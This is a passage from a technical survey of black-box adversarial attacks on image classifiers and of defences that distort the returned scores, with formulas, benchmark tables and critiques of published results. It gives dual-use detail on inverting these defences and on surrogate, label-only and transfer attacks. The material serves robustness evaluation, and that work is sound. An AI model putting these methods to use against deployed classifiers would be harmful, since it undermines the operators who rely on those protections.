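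Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues tested such an attack. The first group tried only averaging against random scaling, and the second added an attack that switches between lowering and raising the loss. This matters because Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and receives the scaled logits, which is all the ratio requires. Until someone runs this attack, the low success rates are weak evidence that random scaling would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

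The ratio would not work everywhere. There is only one difference to use if the classifier has two classes or the service returns only the top two scores. Rounded or saturated probabilities also hide the differences. With a multiplier of 500 and a logit gap of 3, the lower class's probability is e^−1500 times the higher one's, which an ordinary computer stores as zero. The attacker would then have to repeat the query until a small multiplier came up. The ratio also would not work against ordinary noise on the logits, because each class receives its own random error and there is no common factor to cancel.

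## Defences that make the scores point the wrong way

Attackers usually counter random noise in the scores by averaging, but averaging does not help against a defence that distorts the loss trend by a fixed rule. Three published defences work this way. All are output-shaping defences, which alter the returned scores without changing the predicted label. Each does well against attacks that assume the scores are accurate, so the most important test is how well it works against an attacker who adapts to it.

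### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), by Chen and colleagues, divides the range of the true loss L into intervals of length τ, called the period, and reverses the loss trend inside each one. It finds the midpoint c of the interval that contains L and reflects L about it:

c = (floor(L/τ) + 1/2) × τ

observed loss = c − α(L − c)

Here "floor" means rounding down, and α = 1 gives an exact mirror image. With a period of 6, the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and is mirrored around 3, so a true loss of 5 appears as 1, and a true loss of 1 appears as 5. If an attacker's change lowers the true loss from 5 to 1, the attacker sees the loss rise from 1 to 5 and discards the change.

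The scores still have to be roughly right, so the defence can't reverse the trend everywhere. It reverses it within intervals, and the observed loss drops sharply when the true loss falls from one interval into the next. A true loss of 6.1 appears as 11.9, and one of 5.9 appears as 0.1. An attacker who reaches 5.9 is stuck, because every small improvement raises the observed loss. An ordinary random search can only escape with a single change that takes the true loss from 5.9 to below zero.

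To turn the target loss into a full set of scores, AAA takes 100 small optimization steps from the original logits. The steps minimize

|margin − target margin| + 5 × |top probability − calibrated top probability|

where the calibrated probability comes from temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, this raised the processing time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

The two terms can conflict. A logit margin of 1 limits the top probability to 0.73, while a margin of 5 among ten classes puts it between 0.94 and 0.99. If AAA meets its target margins exactly, an image with a true margin of 5 gets a confidence of at most 0.73, and an image with a true margin of 1 gets at least 0.94. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the second term pulls the scores away from the target margin. Opposite errors on different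 images can also cancel.

These are the accuracies under attack after 2,500 queries, with the same classifiers and l-infinity budgets as in their earlier figures for undefended classifiers. "Trained" means adversarial training:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: undefended | Trained | AAA | ImageNet: undefended | Trained | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
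| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.4% | 80.6% | 9.3% | 51.1% | 62.5% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 13.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 20.9% | 47.6% | 67.1% |
| NES | 12.2% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| Bandits | 41.0% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 65.8% | 64.0% | 70.5% |

The main result is 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 Square Attack queries, compared with 0.09% without the defence. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 100 queries. Accuracy was 81.36% at that point, and the next 2,400 queries lowered it by less than one percentage point. One would expect this pattern if a single large change is enough to get some images misclassified and the search makes little progress on the rest.

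### Attacks that change direction

The obvious reply is to keep the changes that raise the observed loss. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. Searching in both directions reduced it to 62.9%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, which replaces the mirror image with a wave:

observed loss = L − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(L − c)/τ)), with α = 0.7

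With a period of 6, the observed loss falls as the true loss drops from 6 to about 4.3, rises until the true loss reaches about 1.7, and then falls again. An attacker who only lowers the observed loss gets stuck at a true loss of about 4.3, where the observed loss is 0.2, and one who only raises it gets stuck at about 1.7, where the observed loss is 5.8. Against AAA-sine, the two adaptive attacks left accuracy at 76.4% and 76.7%, compared with 78.3% for plain Square Attack. However, these tests also stopped at 100 queries, compared with 2,500 in the main experiments.

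In 2026, two groups published nearly the same attack on AAA-sine, which alternates between the two directions:

1. Run an ordinary random search, keeping changes that lower the observed loss.
2. After a set number of rejections in a row, switch to keeping changes that raise it.
3. After the same number of rejections in a row, switch back.
4. Stop when the label changes or the query budget runs out.

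Fu and colleagues switch after 23 rejections. Dashtbani and colleagues, who call their version the Pendulum attack, switch after 5 or 10.

Switching lets the attacker climb out of the valley at 4.3, but sometimes in the wrong direction, because the observed loss also rises towards a hill at a true loss of 7.7, which is further from misclassification. The attacker may need several attempts, so the attack uses many more queries than an ordinary search.

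Fu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. On RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, it reduced the accuracy of AAA-sine from 61.7% to 41.5%. The accuracy of the original mirror-image version fell much further, from 79.9% to 17.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and raised the attack success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. The mean number of queries in successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946.

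In a separate test by Dashtbani and colleagues, raising the query budget from 1,000 to 10,000 increased plain Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine only from 44.0% to 46.2%. The success rate also levelled off against random scaling. Such a plateau may only mean that the attacker is using the wrong search rule.

An attacker who knows the period can also undo the mirror-image version, because reflecting a number twice returns the original. If the period is 6, for example, applying the formula to an observed loss of 1 recovers the true loss of 5. The calibration term makes the recovered loss inexact, but the attacker wouldn't need to switch direction. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack.

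### Dashed Line Defense

AAA-sine fails because its curve is smooth, so the attacker can follow each stretch in one direction or the other. Fu and colleagues published Dashed Line Defense in February 2026 to remove those stretches. It splits every interval into narrow stripes and uses two rules in alternate stripes.

Let b be the lower end of the interval, so that b = floor(L/τ) × τ, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1. The two rules are

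upper branch: observed loss = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower branch: observed loss = b + hτ − h(L − b)

On the upper branch, the observed loss falls as the image gets closer to misclassification. On the lower branch, it rises. The main experiments use τ = 6, h = 0.3 and stripes that are 2% of the period wide, or 0.12. The resulting losses are very different from AAA's:

| True loss | AAA, mirror image | Dashed Line Defense | Branch |
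|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Lower |
| 4.90 | 1.10 | 5.23 | Upper |
| 4.75 | 1.25 | 0.38 | Lower |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 | Upper |
| 0.90 | 5.10 | 1.53 | Lower |

Suppose the attacker's best image has a true loss of 5.00 and an observed loss of 0.30. Every better image in the same interval has a higher observed loss, whichever branch it is on, so an ordinary search rejects it. Switching direction helps only briefly, because the attacker then gets stuck on an upper-branch image.

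The defence changes only the top class's score and keeps it the highest. It takes very little compute, but it makes confidence erratic. With two classes, the images with true losses of 5.00 and 4.90 both have a true confidence of 0.99, but the defence returns 0.57 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Fu and colleagues show that the margin changes by at most τ, but they do not report calibration error.

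They tested it with four versions of Square Attack. The standard version keeps only improvements, and the reversing version switches direction as described above. The exploring version also accepts half of the changes that make the observed loss worse. The annealing version accepts a worse change with probability

exp(−increase in observed loss / T)

where the "temperature" T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% after each step. It returns to 25 after 20 rejections in a row. These are the accuracies under attack after 2,500 queries:

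| Classifier | Attack | Undefended | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA, mirror image | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| | Exploring | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| | Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| | Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y | Standard | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
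| | Exploring | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| | Annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| | Reversing | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T | Standard | 15.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| | Exploring | 56.7% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| | Annealing | 78.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| | Reversing | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 40.6% | 90.9% |

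Dashed Line Defense clearly withstands the reversing attack. Its lowest accuracy on each classifier comes from annealing, and Fu and colleagues treat that figure as its accuracy against the best available attack. But annealing is a poor attack, leaving even the undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack leaves it with 1.6%.

The reason is the high temperature. At T = 25, the attacker accepts an increase of 6, a whole period, 79% of the time. Even without a reset, T takes more than 1,000 steps to fall to 1, so for much of the attack the search is close to a random walk and the scores have little effect on it. Annealing therefore gets similar results with and without the defence. In a further test with an l2 budget of 10, it left MaxViT-T with 81.5% accuracy when defended and 81.6% when undefended. The 60.9% for the defended WideResNet mostly measures how well a nearly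 random search does.

### What the theorem promises

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard attack's success, even with unlimited queries. The theorem covers a variant that picks the branch at random for each query, choosing the upper one with probability p. It assumes that the original image has a true loss of at least τ and that no single step changes the true loss by as much as ε. The attack then succeeds with probability at most

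p^floor((τ − ε)/ε)

The attacker has to cross the last interval in many small steps, and the first step that lands on the lower branch ends the search. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the limit is about 0.05%.

In the experiments, the standard attack beat the deterministic defence on about 28% of the WideResNet images and the random variant on about 30%. For the theorem to allow this with p = 0.5, the exponent can't be more than 1, so a single step must be able to change the loss by more than 2. The theorem's limit on the success rate is 50% with ε = 3 and 100% with ε = 6. Such large steps are plausible with Square Attack because it uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from its first query. Some images probably also start with a true loss below 6, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Fu and colleagues do not report how many images meet either assumption.

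A second theorem gives a minimum for the expected number of times the reversing attack must switch direction:

2 × floor((τ − 2ε)/ε) × p(1 − p)

With the same numbers, this comes to 5 switches. At 23 rejections per switch, the attacker wastes about 115 of its 2,500 queries, so the effect predicted by the theorem would not be enough to make the attack impractical. The defence did far better in the experiments, partly because the proof assumes that the attacker's proposals always lower the true loss.

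### Undoing the dashed line

The four attacks in the table use only a different search rule. None of them tries to recover the true loss, although this is easy for an attacker who knows τ and h. Within each interval, the lower branch produces observed losses up to b + hτ and the upper branch produces the ones above that. The observed loss therefore reveals the branch. Let r be the observed loss minus b, where b is now the observed loss rounded down to a multiple of τ. Then

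true loss = b + (r − hτ)/(1 − h) if r is above hτ

true loss = b + (hτ − r)/h otherwise

For an observed loss of 5.23, this gives (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9, and for 0.30 it gives (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. Both match the table of mappings. The attacker needs only one query per image and doesn't need to know where the stripes are. They can then run an ordinary Square Attack on the recovered loss, essentially as if the classifier were undefended.

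Fu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the defence, but only for the random variant. This attacker repeats each query until two different readings appear, then uses the larger, which must come from the upper branch. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three. They chose the deterministic version to prevent this attack, but the same attacker can get the true loss from it with a single query.

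An attacker who doesn't know τ and h might be able to work them out by blending one photograph gradually into another and querying each step. This would trace out the two branches, and the same constants would hold for every other image. Rounding would make this harder, because recovering the loss from the lower branch multiplies any error by 1/h, or about 3.3.

An attacker may have an even simpler option, because the defence changes only the top score and doesn't distort the gaps between the other logits. In the earlier cat example, the logits for cat, dog and fox changed from 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 to 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0 as the image approached misclassification, so the gap between dog and fox rose from 1.5 to 1.9. An attacker could ignore the cat score and try to raise this gap. The gap is an imperfect guide because it doesn't reflect how far the cat score has fallen. Fu and colleagues used only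 the margin loss, so their results don't show how well the defence would work against this attack.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

Gradient Confusion Defense (Javeri and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of each logit with respect to each pixel value, to choose scores that should lead the attacker in the wrong direction. The other two defences reshape the loss without regard to how it depends on the pixels.

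Whether the attacker makes progress depends on the angle θ between the gradient of the true loss and the gradient of the observed loss. At 0 degrees, the attacker follows the right direction. At 90 degrees, following the observed gradient makes no progress, and above 90 degrees it moves the image away from misclassification. The defence tries to minimize the dot product of the two gradients while keeping the predicted label the same and the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities at or below 0.5.

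The angle θ also matters for random search. If both losses are linear, a random change lowers one and raises the other with probability θ/180, because the directions that do this form two wedges, each θ degrees wide, in a 360-degree circle.

On ten ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured angles of 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, many of them near 50. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean stayed between about 25 and 28 degrees. At 50 degrees, the error rate is 28%, and a random-search attacker still makes 44% of normal progress if half the proposals are good. At 27 degrees, the attacker makes 70% of normal progress. All the reported angles are below 90 degrees, so an attacker who follows the observed gradient would still lower the true loss.

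Part of the reason is that the defence can do little to change the gradient's direction. It computes the observed gradient as though the returned probabilities came from ordinary logits with the original Jacobian. Under that approximation, raising the top class's logit always raises the observed loss, and raising the runner-up's always lowers it. With only two classes, the direction cannot change.

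Even so, the defence performs well against ordinary attacks. These are the success rates within 1,000 queries:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18: undefended | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion | ImageNet ViT-B/16: AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% |
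| Bandits, l-infinity | 98.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| Square Attack, l2 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Bandits, l2 | 82.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 3.4% |

It beats AAA-sine against every attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier, but loses to it against three of the five on ViT-B/16.

The angles do not fully explain these results. A wrong angle should raise the number of queries per success, but on CIFAR-10, successful l-infinity Square Attacks took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended classifier. The search seems instead to stall after a few lucky changes. One possible cause is that a numerical optimizer recalculates the scores for every image, so the observed loss may jump between similar images.

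Javeri and colleagues also report a puzzling mean angle of only 8 to 10 degrees for AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, although AAA-sine with their settings reverses the slope over about 40% of each period. They may have computed the angles with the defence's own approximation instead of from differences between the scores an attacker would receive.

### Does the error bound apply to real images?

Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the defence makes a random-search attacker decide wrongly. When the defence answers every query, the probability of an error is at least

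θ/180 − (μd/√(2π)) × (C + C̃)

Here μ is the attacker's step size and d is the number of pixel values. C is the greatest rate at which the gradient of the true loss can change, divided by that gradient's length, and C̃ is the same ratio for the observed loss. The subtracted term accounts for curvature and grows with d.

For an image with 150,528 values and a step size of 0.001, the factor in front of C + C̃ is about 60. With an angle of 50 degrees, the bound is above zero only if C + C̃ is less than 0.005, so moving the image by an l2 distance of 1 must change the gradient by no more than about half a percent of its length. With a step size of 0.05, which is closer to the changes that Square Attack makes, the factor is about 3,000 and the limit on C + C̃ falls to about 0.0001.

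A lower bound below zero does not constrain a probability. Javeri and colleagues do not estimate C or C̃, so they don't show that the bound applies to any classifier they tested. The margin loss also has a kink wherever the runner-up class changes, so it doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness assumption everywhere.

Their theorem on gradient estimation has a different problem. It gives an upper limit on the average size of the true gradient during an attack, and this limit goes to infinity as the defence answers a larger share of the queries. An infinite limit allows a gradient of any size, so the theorem can't show whether the attacker makes progress, although they interpret it as showing that the defence stops the attacker.

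### Adaptive tests and costs

Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion Defense on ViT-B/16 with two adaptive attacks. Averaging ten readings succeeded on 24.0% of images and the Pendulum attack on 30.1%, both below the 33.8% for plain Square Attack. Averaging counters random noise, and the Pendulum attack was a response to AAA-sine. Because neither is adapted to Gradient Confusion Defense, the paper's worst adaptive result of 30.1% overstates the defence's robustness.

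A better test would use scores that the defence does not adjust. On ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities and then rescales the whole list to add up to 1, so the ratios between the other 980 are normally still accurate. An attacker could combine those 980 into a new loss or try to raise one of those classes to the top. Javeri and colleagues did not try either.

Gradient Confusion Defense also needs more computation than the other two, and it needs access to the model itself to compute the Jacobian. AAA and Dashed Line Defense use only the scores, so a company can add them to a classifier it can't inspect. Javeri and colleagues report that Gradient Confusion Defense adds about 15% to processing time. This is surprisingly little, because a single backward pass through a network usually takes longer than the forward pass that produces the scores.

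It also distorts the scores more than AAA-sine does. For each image, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average over 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.28 for AAA-sine. That average exceeds the defence's own limit of 0.5, and the highest value was 1.25. This is probably because the defence rescales the probabilities, and sometimes corrects the top class, after applying the limit. Users who depend on the limit should measure the final scores.

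### Is this real protection?

Chen and colleagues argue that misleading scores are real protection because the attacker sees only the output, whether the defender changes the image, the model or the scores. Changing the scores also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with noise or adversarial training. They add that a real attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and has to use queries and effort to find out.

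Critics object that these defences don't move the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, so every adversarial example that existed before the defence still exists, at the same distance from the original image. Chen and colleagues accept this and say that AAA doesn't stop transfer or decision-based attacks. Fu and colleagues likewise say that their defence has no effect on attacks that use only labels. The two sides therefore disagree only about how much it matters that other attacks are still possible.

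Some of the best evidence is in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper. They attacked the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with RamBoAttack, which uses only labels, and compared it with Square Attack. These are the accuracies after 2,500 queries:

| l2 budget | Undefended, RamBoAttack | Undefended, Square Attack | AAA, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 18.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.0 | 94.7% | 2.2% | 90.0% |
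| 1.5 | 94.1% | 0.3% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 0.02% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 0.01% | 63.5% |

RamBoAttack uses only the labels, which AAA leaves unchanged, so it should work equally well with or without the defence. With a distance budget of 1.5 or less, it barely reduces accuracy in 2,500 queries, so AAA protects against an attacker who has to choose between these two attacks. With a distance budget of 2.5, the attacker can ignore the scores and use RamBoAttack to reduce accuracy to 10.4%, so the 63.5% in the last column is misleading. More queries would presumably help RamBoAttack at smaller distances too.

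The protection also depends on the attacker not learning how the defence works, which is a weak assumption because all three methods are published and their code is public. The figures cited here for Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense all come from their designers. AAA has also been tested by others, and the reversing attack seriously weakened it in two separate groups' tests. Both groups were proposing rival defences and had an interest in that result, but they reached it with different classifiers and datasets.

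A defender can reduce the risk by combining score shaping with adversarial training, which, unlike shaping, moves the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, adversarial training alone kept 67.4% accuracy against Square Attack, and adding AAA raised this to 80.1%. The combination does no better than AAA alone, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 94.8% to 87.0%. But if an attacker finds a way to undo the shaping, accuracy under the same attack should fall to about 67% rather than nearly zero.

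## Attacks that use a second model, labels only, or no queries

An output-shaping defence only hinders attackers who rely on the scores. An attacker who distrusts the scores, or can make only a few queries, can take most of the guidance from another classifier, use only the predicted label, or create the altered image without querying the target and submit it once.

### What a second model's gradient is worth

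A surrogate is a model that the attacker has in full and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradient without querying the target. This gradient differs from the target's, but even a weak resemblance saves many queries. By the cosine formula for NES, an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the target's gradient takes about 1,500 pairs of probes, or 3,000 queries, on an image with 150,528 values. A surrogate whose gradient is that similar to the target's gives an equally accurate estimate with no queries.

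Two queries are enough to check the surrogate's direction. Let v be its gradient, scaled to length 1, and let α be the cosine between v and the target's gradient g. Querying x + hv and x − hv gives the slope of the target's loss along v, which is α|g|. If the slope is close to zero, the surrogate is no help for this image. If the attacker also tests n random directions in d dimensions and combines everything by least squares, the squared cosine of the result is about

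α² + (1 − α²) × n/d

With α = 0.1, adding 50 random directions raises this only from 0.0100 to 0.0103. They matter only when the surrogate is nearly useless.

Published attacks combine the two sources in different ways. Zheng and colleagues describe P-RGF, which estimates the gradient from random probes steered by the surrogate's gradient, and Subspace Attack, which searches only directions derived from surrogates. GFCS steps along surrogate gradients and switches to other directions when those fail.

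### BASES: searching over 20 weights

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, shrink the search much further. Their attack, BASES, gives each of 20 surrogates a weight and searches for good weights instead of good pixel values:

1. Give every surrogate a weight of 1/20.
2. Use the surrogates' gradients to build an image within the perturbation budget that minimizes the weighted sum of their losses. This takes no queries.
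3. Query the target with the image, and stop if the attack has succeeded.
4. Pick one surrogate. Make two new sets of weights, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered, and rescale each set to add up to 1.
5. Build an image from each set, query both, and keep the weights that gave the lower loss. Stop if either image succeeds.
6. Go back to line 4 with another surrogate.

For example, with three surrogates, raising the first weight by 0.1 changes the weights from 0.33 each to about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30. Adjusting all 20 weights once takes 41 queries, including the initial query, and Cai and colleagues stop at 50 queries.

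They compared BASES with two other surrogate-assisted attacks on targeted attacks against ImageNet classifiers, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations and searches over that network's inputs. Each entry gives the mean number of queries, with the success rate in brackets:

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |
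| TREMBA | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |

P-RGF hardly ever succeeded at targeted attacks within 500 queries. In untargeted attacks, it succeeded on about 93% of images and averaged around 160 queries, while BASES averaged 1.2 queries.

BASES does more computation so that it needs fewer queries. Building one image with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on Cai and colleagues' graphics card, so an attack that uses 50 queries takes about 15 minutes.

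The attack gains surprisingly little from the target's scores. VGG-19 gave the chosen label to 54% of the first images, which were built before the attacker had seen any score. Successful untargeted attacks took a mean of 1.2 queries, so at least 80% of them must have needed only one.

Cai and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't read the target's scores. They ran BASES against VGG-19 as a practice target, saved every image it produced, and tried those images in order on other classifiers, checking only the label. This targeted attack fooled five of the six classifiers on nearly every image. On the sixth, the large transformer ViT-L/16, success rose from 18% with the first image to 63% with the full set.

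### What if the attacker has no similar data?

These results assume the attacker has good surrogates. All 20 surrogates came from Torchvision, a public library, and were trained on ImageNet, as were the main targets. They included close relatives of each target in the table: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, two larger DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. A company's classifier, trained on private images of its products, may have no such relatives.

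The test on Google Cloud Vision is better evidence on this point, because Cai and colleagues knew neither its model nor its full list of labels. BASES succeeded on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries and a budget of 12/255. However, they counted any change in the top label as a success, and the service has many overlapping labels, so some changes could be from one correct description to another.

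An attacker without a surrogate can train one on the target's answers. *Back in Black* describes the original form of this attack, in which the attacker has part of the target's training data, asks the target to label it, and trains a classifier on the result. QueryNet, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, needs neither training data nor a pre-trained model. It attacks many images at once and repeats three steps:

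1. Each helper network uses its own gradient to propose a changed version of every image.
2. The helpers estimate the loss of all the proposals, and the attacker submits only the most promising version of each image.
3. The attacker adds the target's scores to the training set and retrains the helpers to reproduce them, adjusting their architecture as well as their parameters.

Chen and colleagues report that QueryNet needs 45% to 97% fewer queries than Square Attack. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with an l2 budget of 3, the mean number of queries fell from 70.0 to 9.5. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, QueryNet fooled MNASNet, an ImageNet classifier, on every image with a mean of 24.0 queries. The 11 targets included two commercial models, and every submitted image had pixel values in whole colour levels. Chen and the second author also led the work on AAA.

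The low averages depend on attacking many images together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a single round of queries on 9,500 images yields 9,500 training examples. At 9.5 queries per image, an attack of that size would still take about 90,000 queries, and an attacker who wants to alter just one photograph can't spread the queries over many images.

QueryNet also depends on the scores more than BASES does, because the helpers are trained on whatever the target returns. If a defence reversed the loss trend, the helpers would learn the reversed trend. But the altered scores still give the correct label, so an attacker could retrain the helpers on labels alone, although they would learn less from each query.

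### A diffusion model instead of a surrogate

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) points out that many attacks that bring in outside knowledge still need either a surrogate that resembles the target or extra training. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* avoids both with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The attack uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator:

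1. Convert the photograph into the generator's compressed representation, called a latent, and run the last five generation steps backwards, so that the latent becomes partly noise.
2. Run an ordinary score-based attack on the latent, decoding it into a picture for each query.
3. Remove some of the noise, and attack again.
4. Repeat line 3 until the fifth step has removed the last of the noise.

The score-based attack runs six times with 60 or 120 queries each time, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. One optional addition uses a query per step to find the target model's second-ranked class and pushes the image towards it, which brings the total to 365 with 60-query runs. Another searches for a slightly altered text prompt and raises the total to 665.

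Eleven ImageNet classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy on the unaltered images. Running ZO-signSGD on the latent reduced this to 21.3% after 360 queries and 12.1% after 720. Also pushing the images towards the classifier's second-ranked class reduced it to 11.7% with 365 queries, but made them look less natural. The prompt search reduced accuracy to 15.4% with 665 queries, so for this attack it was better to use the extra queries on the latent.

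The usual ranking of attacks is reversed here. With 720 queries, Square Attack left 24.1% accuracy, twice as much as ZO-signSGD left. Square Attack's solid patches suit the first layer of a convolutional network, but a patch in the latent doesn't produce a solid patch in the image.

These figures can't be compared with results under an ordinary perturbation budget, because the attack sets no limit on how far the final pixels may move. Its results instead include a statistical measure of how natural the whole set of images looks. The attack also needs accurate scores. It reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers to 9.6% on average with 720 queries, but those classifiers don't alter their scores.

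### Following the boundary with labels alone

A decision-based attacker can't tell whether a small change to the original photograph has helped, because the label stays the same. Most of these attacks therefore start from an image that the target already mislabels and bring it closer to the original. HopSkipJump is the standard example:

1. Find a starting image that the target mislabels, such as random noise or a photograph of something else.
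2. Blend it with the original, and use binary search to find the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance.
3. Draw random directions u and query the image a short way along each. Record +1 if the target mislabels the result and −1 if it doesn't.
4. Multiply each direction by its +1 or −1 and average them. The result points roughly away from the correct class.
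5. Step in that direction, halving the step until the target mislabels the result.
6. Go back to line 2 with the new image, unless the query budget has run out.

The attack succeeds if the final image is within the perturbation budget.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the true gradient of the loss was (2, −1), and the directions were (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Suppose the image is now exactly on the decision boundary. The first direction raises the loss, so the label is correct and the attacker records −1. The second lowers it, giving +1. The average is

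[−(1, 0.5) + (−0.5, 1)] / 2 = (−0.75, 0.25)

The ideal direction is (−2, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0.99. Two labels were enough for an almost perfect estimate.

Line 3 works only near the boundary. Further away, every probe gets the same label, and the average is just a random direction. On a flat boundary, the cosine of an estimate from n probes is about

1 / √(1 + (π/2) × d/n)

This is the NES formula with the number of probes divided by π/2, or about 1.57. An NES probe takes two queries and a label probe takes one, so labels are no worse than scores on the boundary. Label-only attacks need many queries mainly because the attacker has to find the boundary again after every step and usually starts far from the original photograph.

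### How many queries labels take

Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, measured HopSkipJump at small query budgets on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their own attack, SQBA, starts with gradients from a surrogate and uses random probes like those in HopSkipJump only when it gets stuck. These are the success rates within the same distance limit:

| Target | Attack | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
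|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 60.5% |
| | SQBA | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | HopSkipJump | 3.9% | 23.4% | 67.6% | 85.6% |
| | SQBA | 72.0% | 83.6% | 91.1% | 97.6% |

SQBA's advantage is largest at 100 queries, probably because many of its first images already transfer from the surrogate. Its success rate also depends on which surrogate it uses. On ResNet-18 after 100 queries, it was 38.4% with MobileNet-V2 and 28.1% with GoogLeNet. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker has a surrogate that imitates the target well, so the objection about similar data also applies here.

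*Back in Black* mentions SurFree, which can find an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer without a surrogate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) presents a newer attack, Prior-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. It can use gradients from several surrogates and gives less weight to unhelpful ones.

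More queries don't always help if the attacker ignores rounding. The diffusion paper also adapted HopSkipJump to the latent and tested it on ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries but 45.2% after 7,200. The extra queries had moved the images so close to the decision boundary that many returned to the correct class when their colour values were rounded to whole numbers for saving. A tester should therefore round every candidate before submitting it and count only images that are still misclassified after saving.

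### Why altered scores don't matter here

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, Gradient Confusion Defense and Random Logit Scaling all leave the predicted label unchanged. Every probe in HopSkipJump therefore gets the same +1 or −1, and the attack proceeds as it would on the undefended model.

Decision-based attacks don't need a consistent loss trend, but they do need consistent labels, and noise on the input or inside the network can change the label. HopSkipJump is especially vulnerable because it keeps returning to the boundary, where a tiny disturbance is enough to do this. A wrong label can send the binary search to the wrong place, and wrong labels among the probes make the estimated direction less accurate. The attacker can reduce both problems by repeating queries and taking the most common label.

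### Transfer attacks: no queries at all

A transfer attacker builds the image on a surrogate and, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies, makes no queries to the target while doing so. A common method, MI-FGSM, uses the gradient g of the surrogate's training loss, which rises as the prediction gets worse. It keeps a running total m and repeats

m ← μm + g / |g|₁

x ← x + η · sign(m), clipped to the perturbation budget

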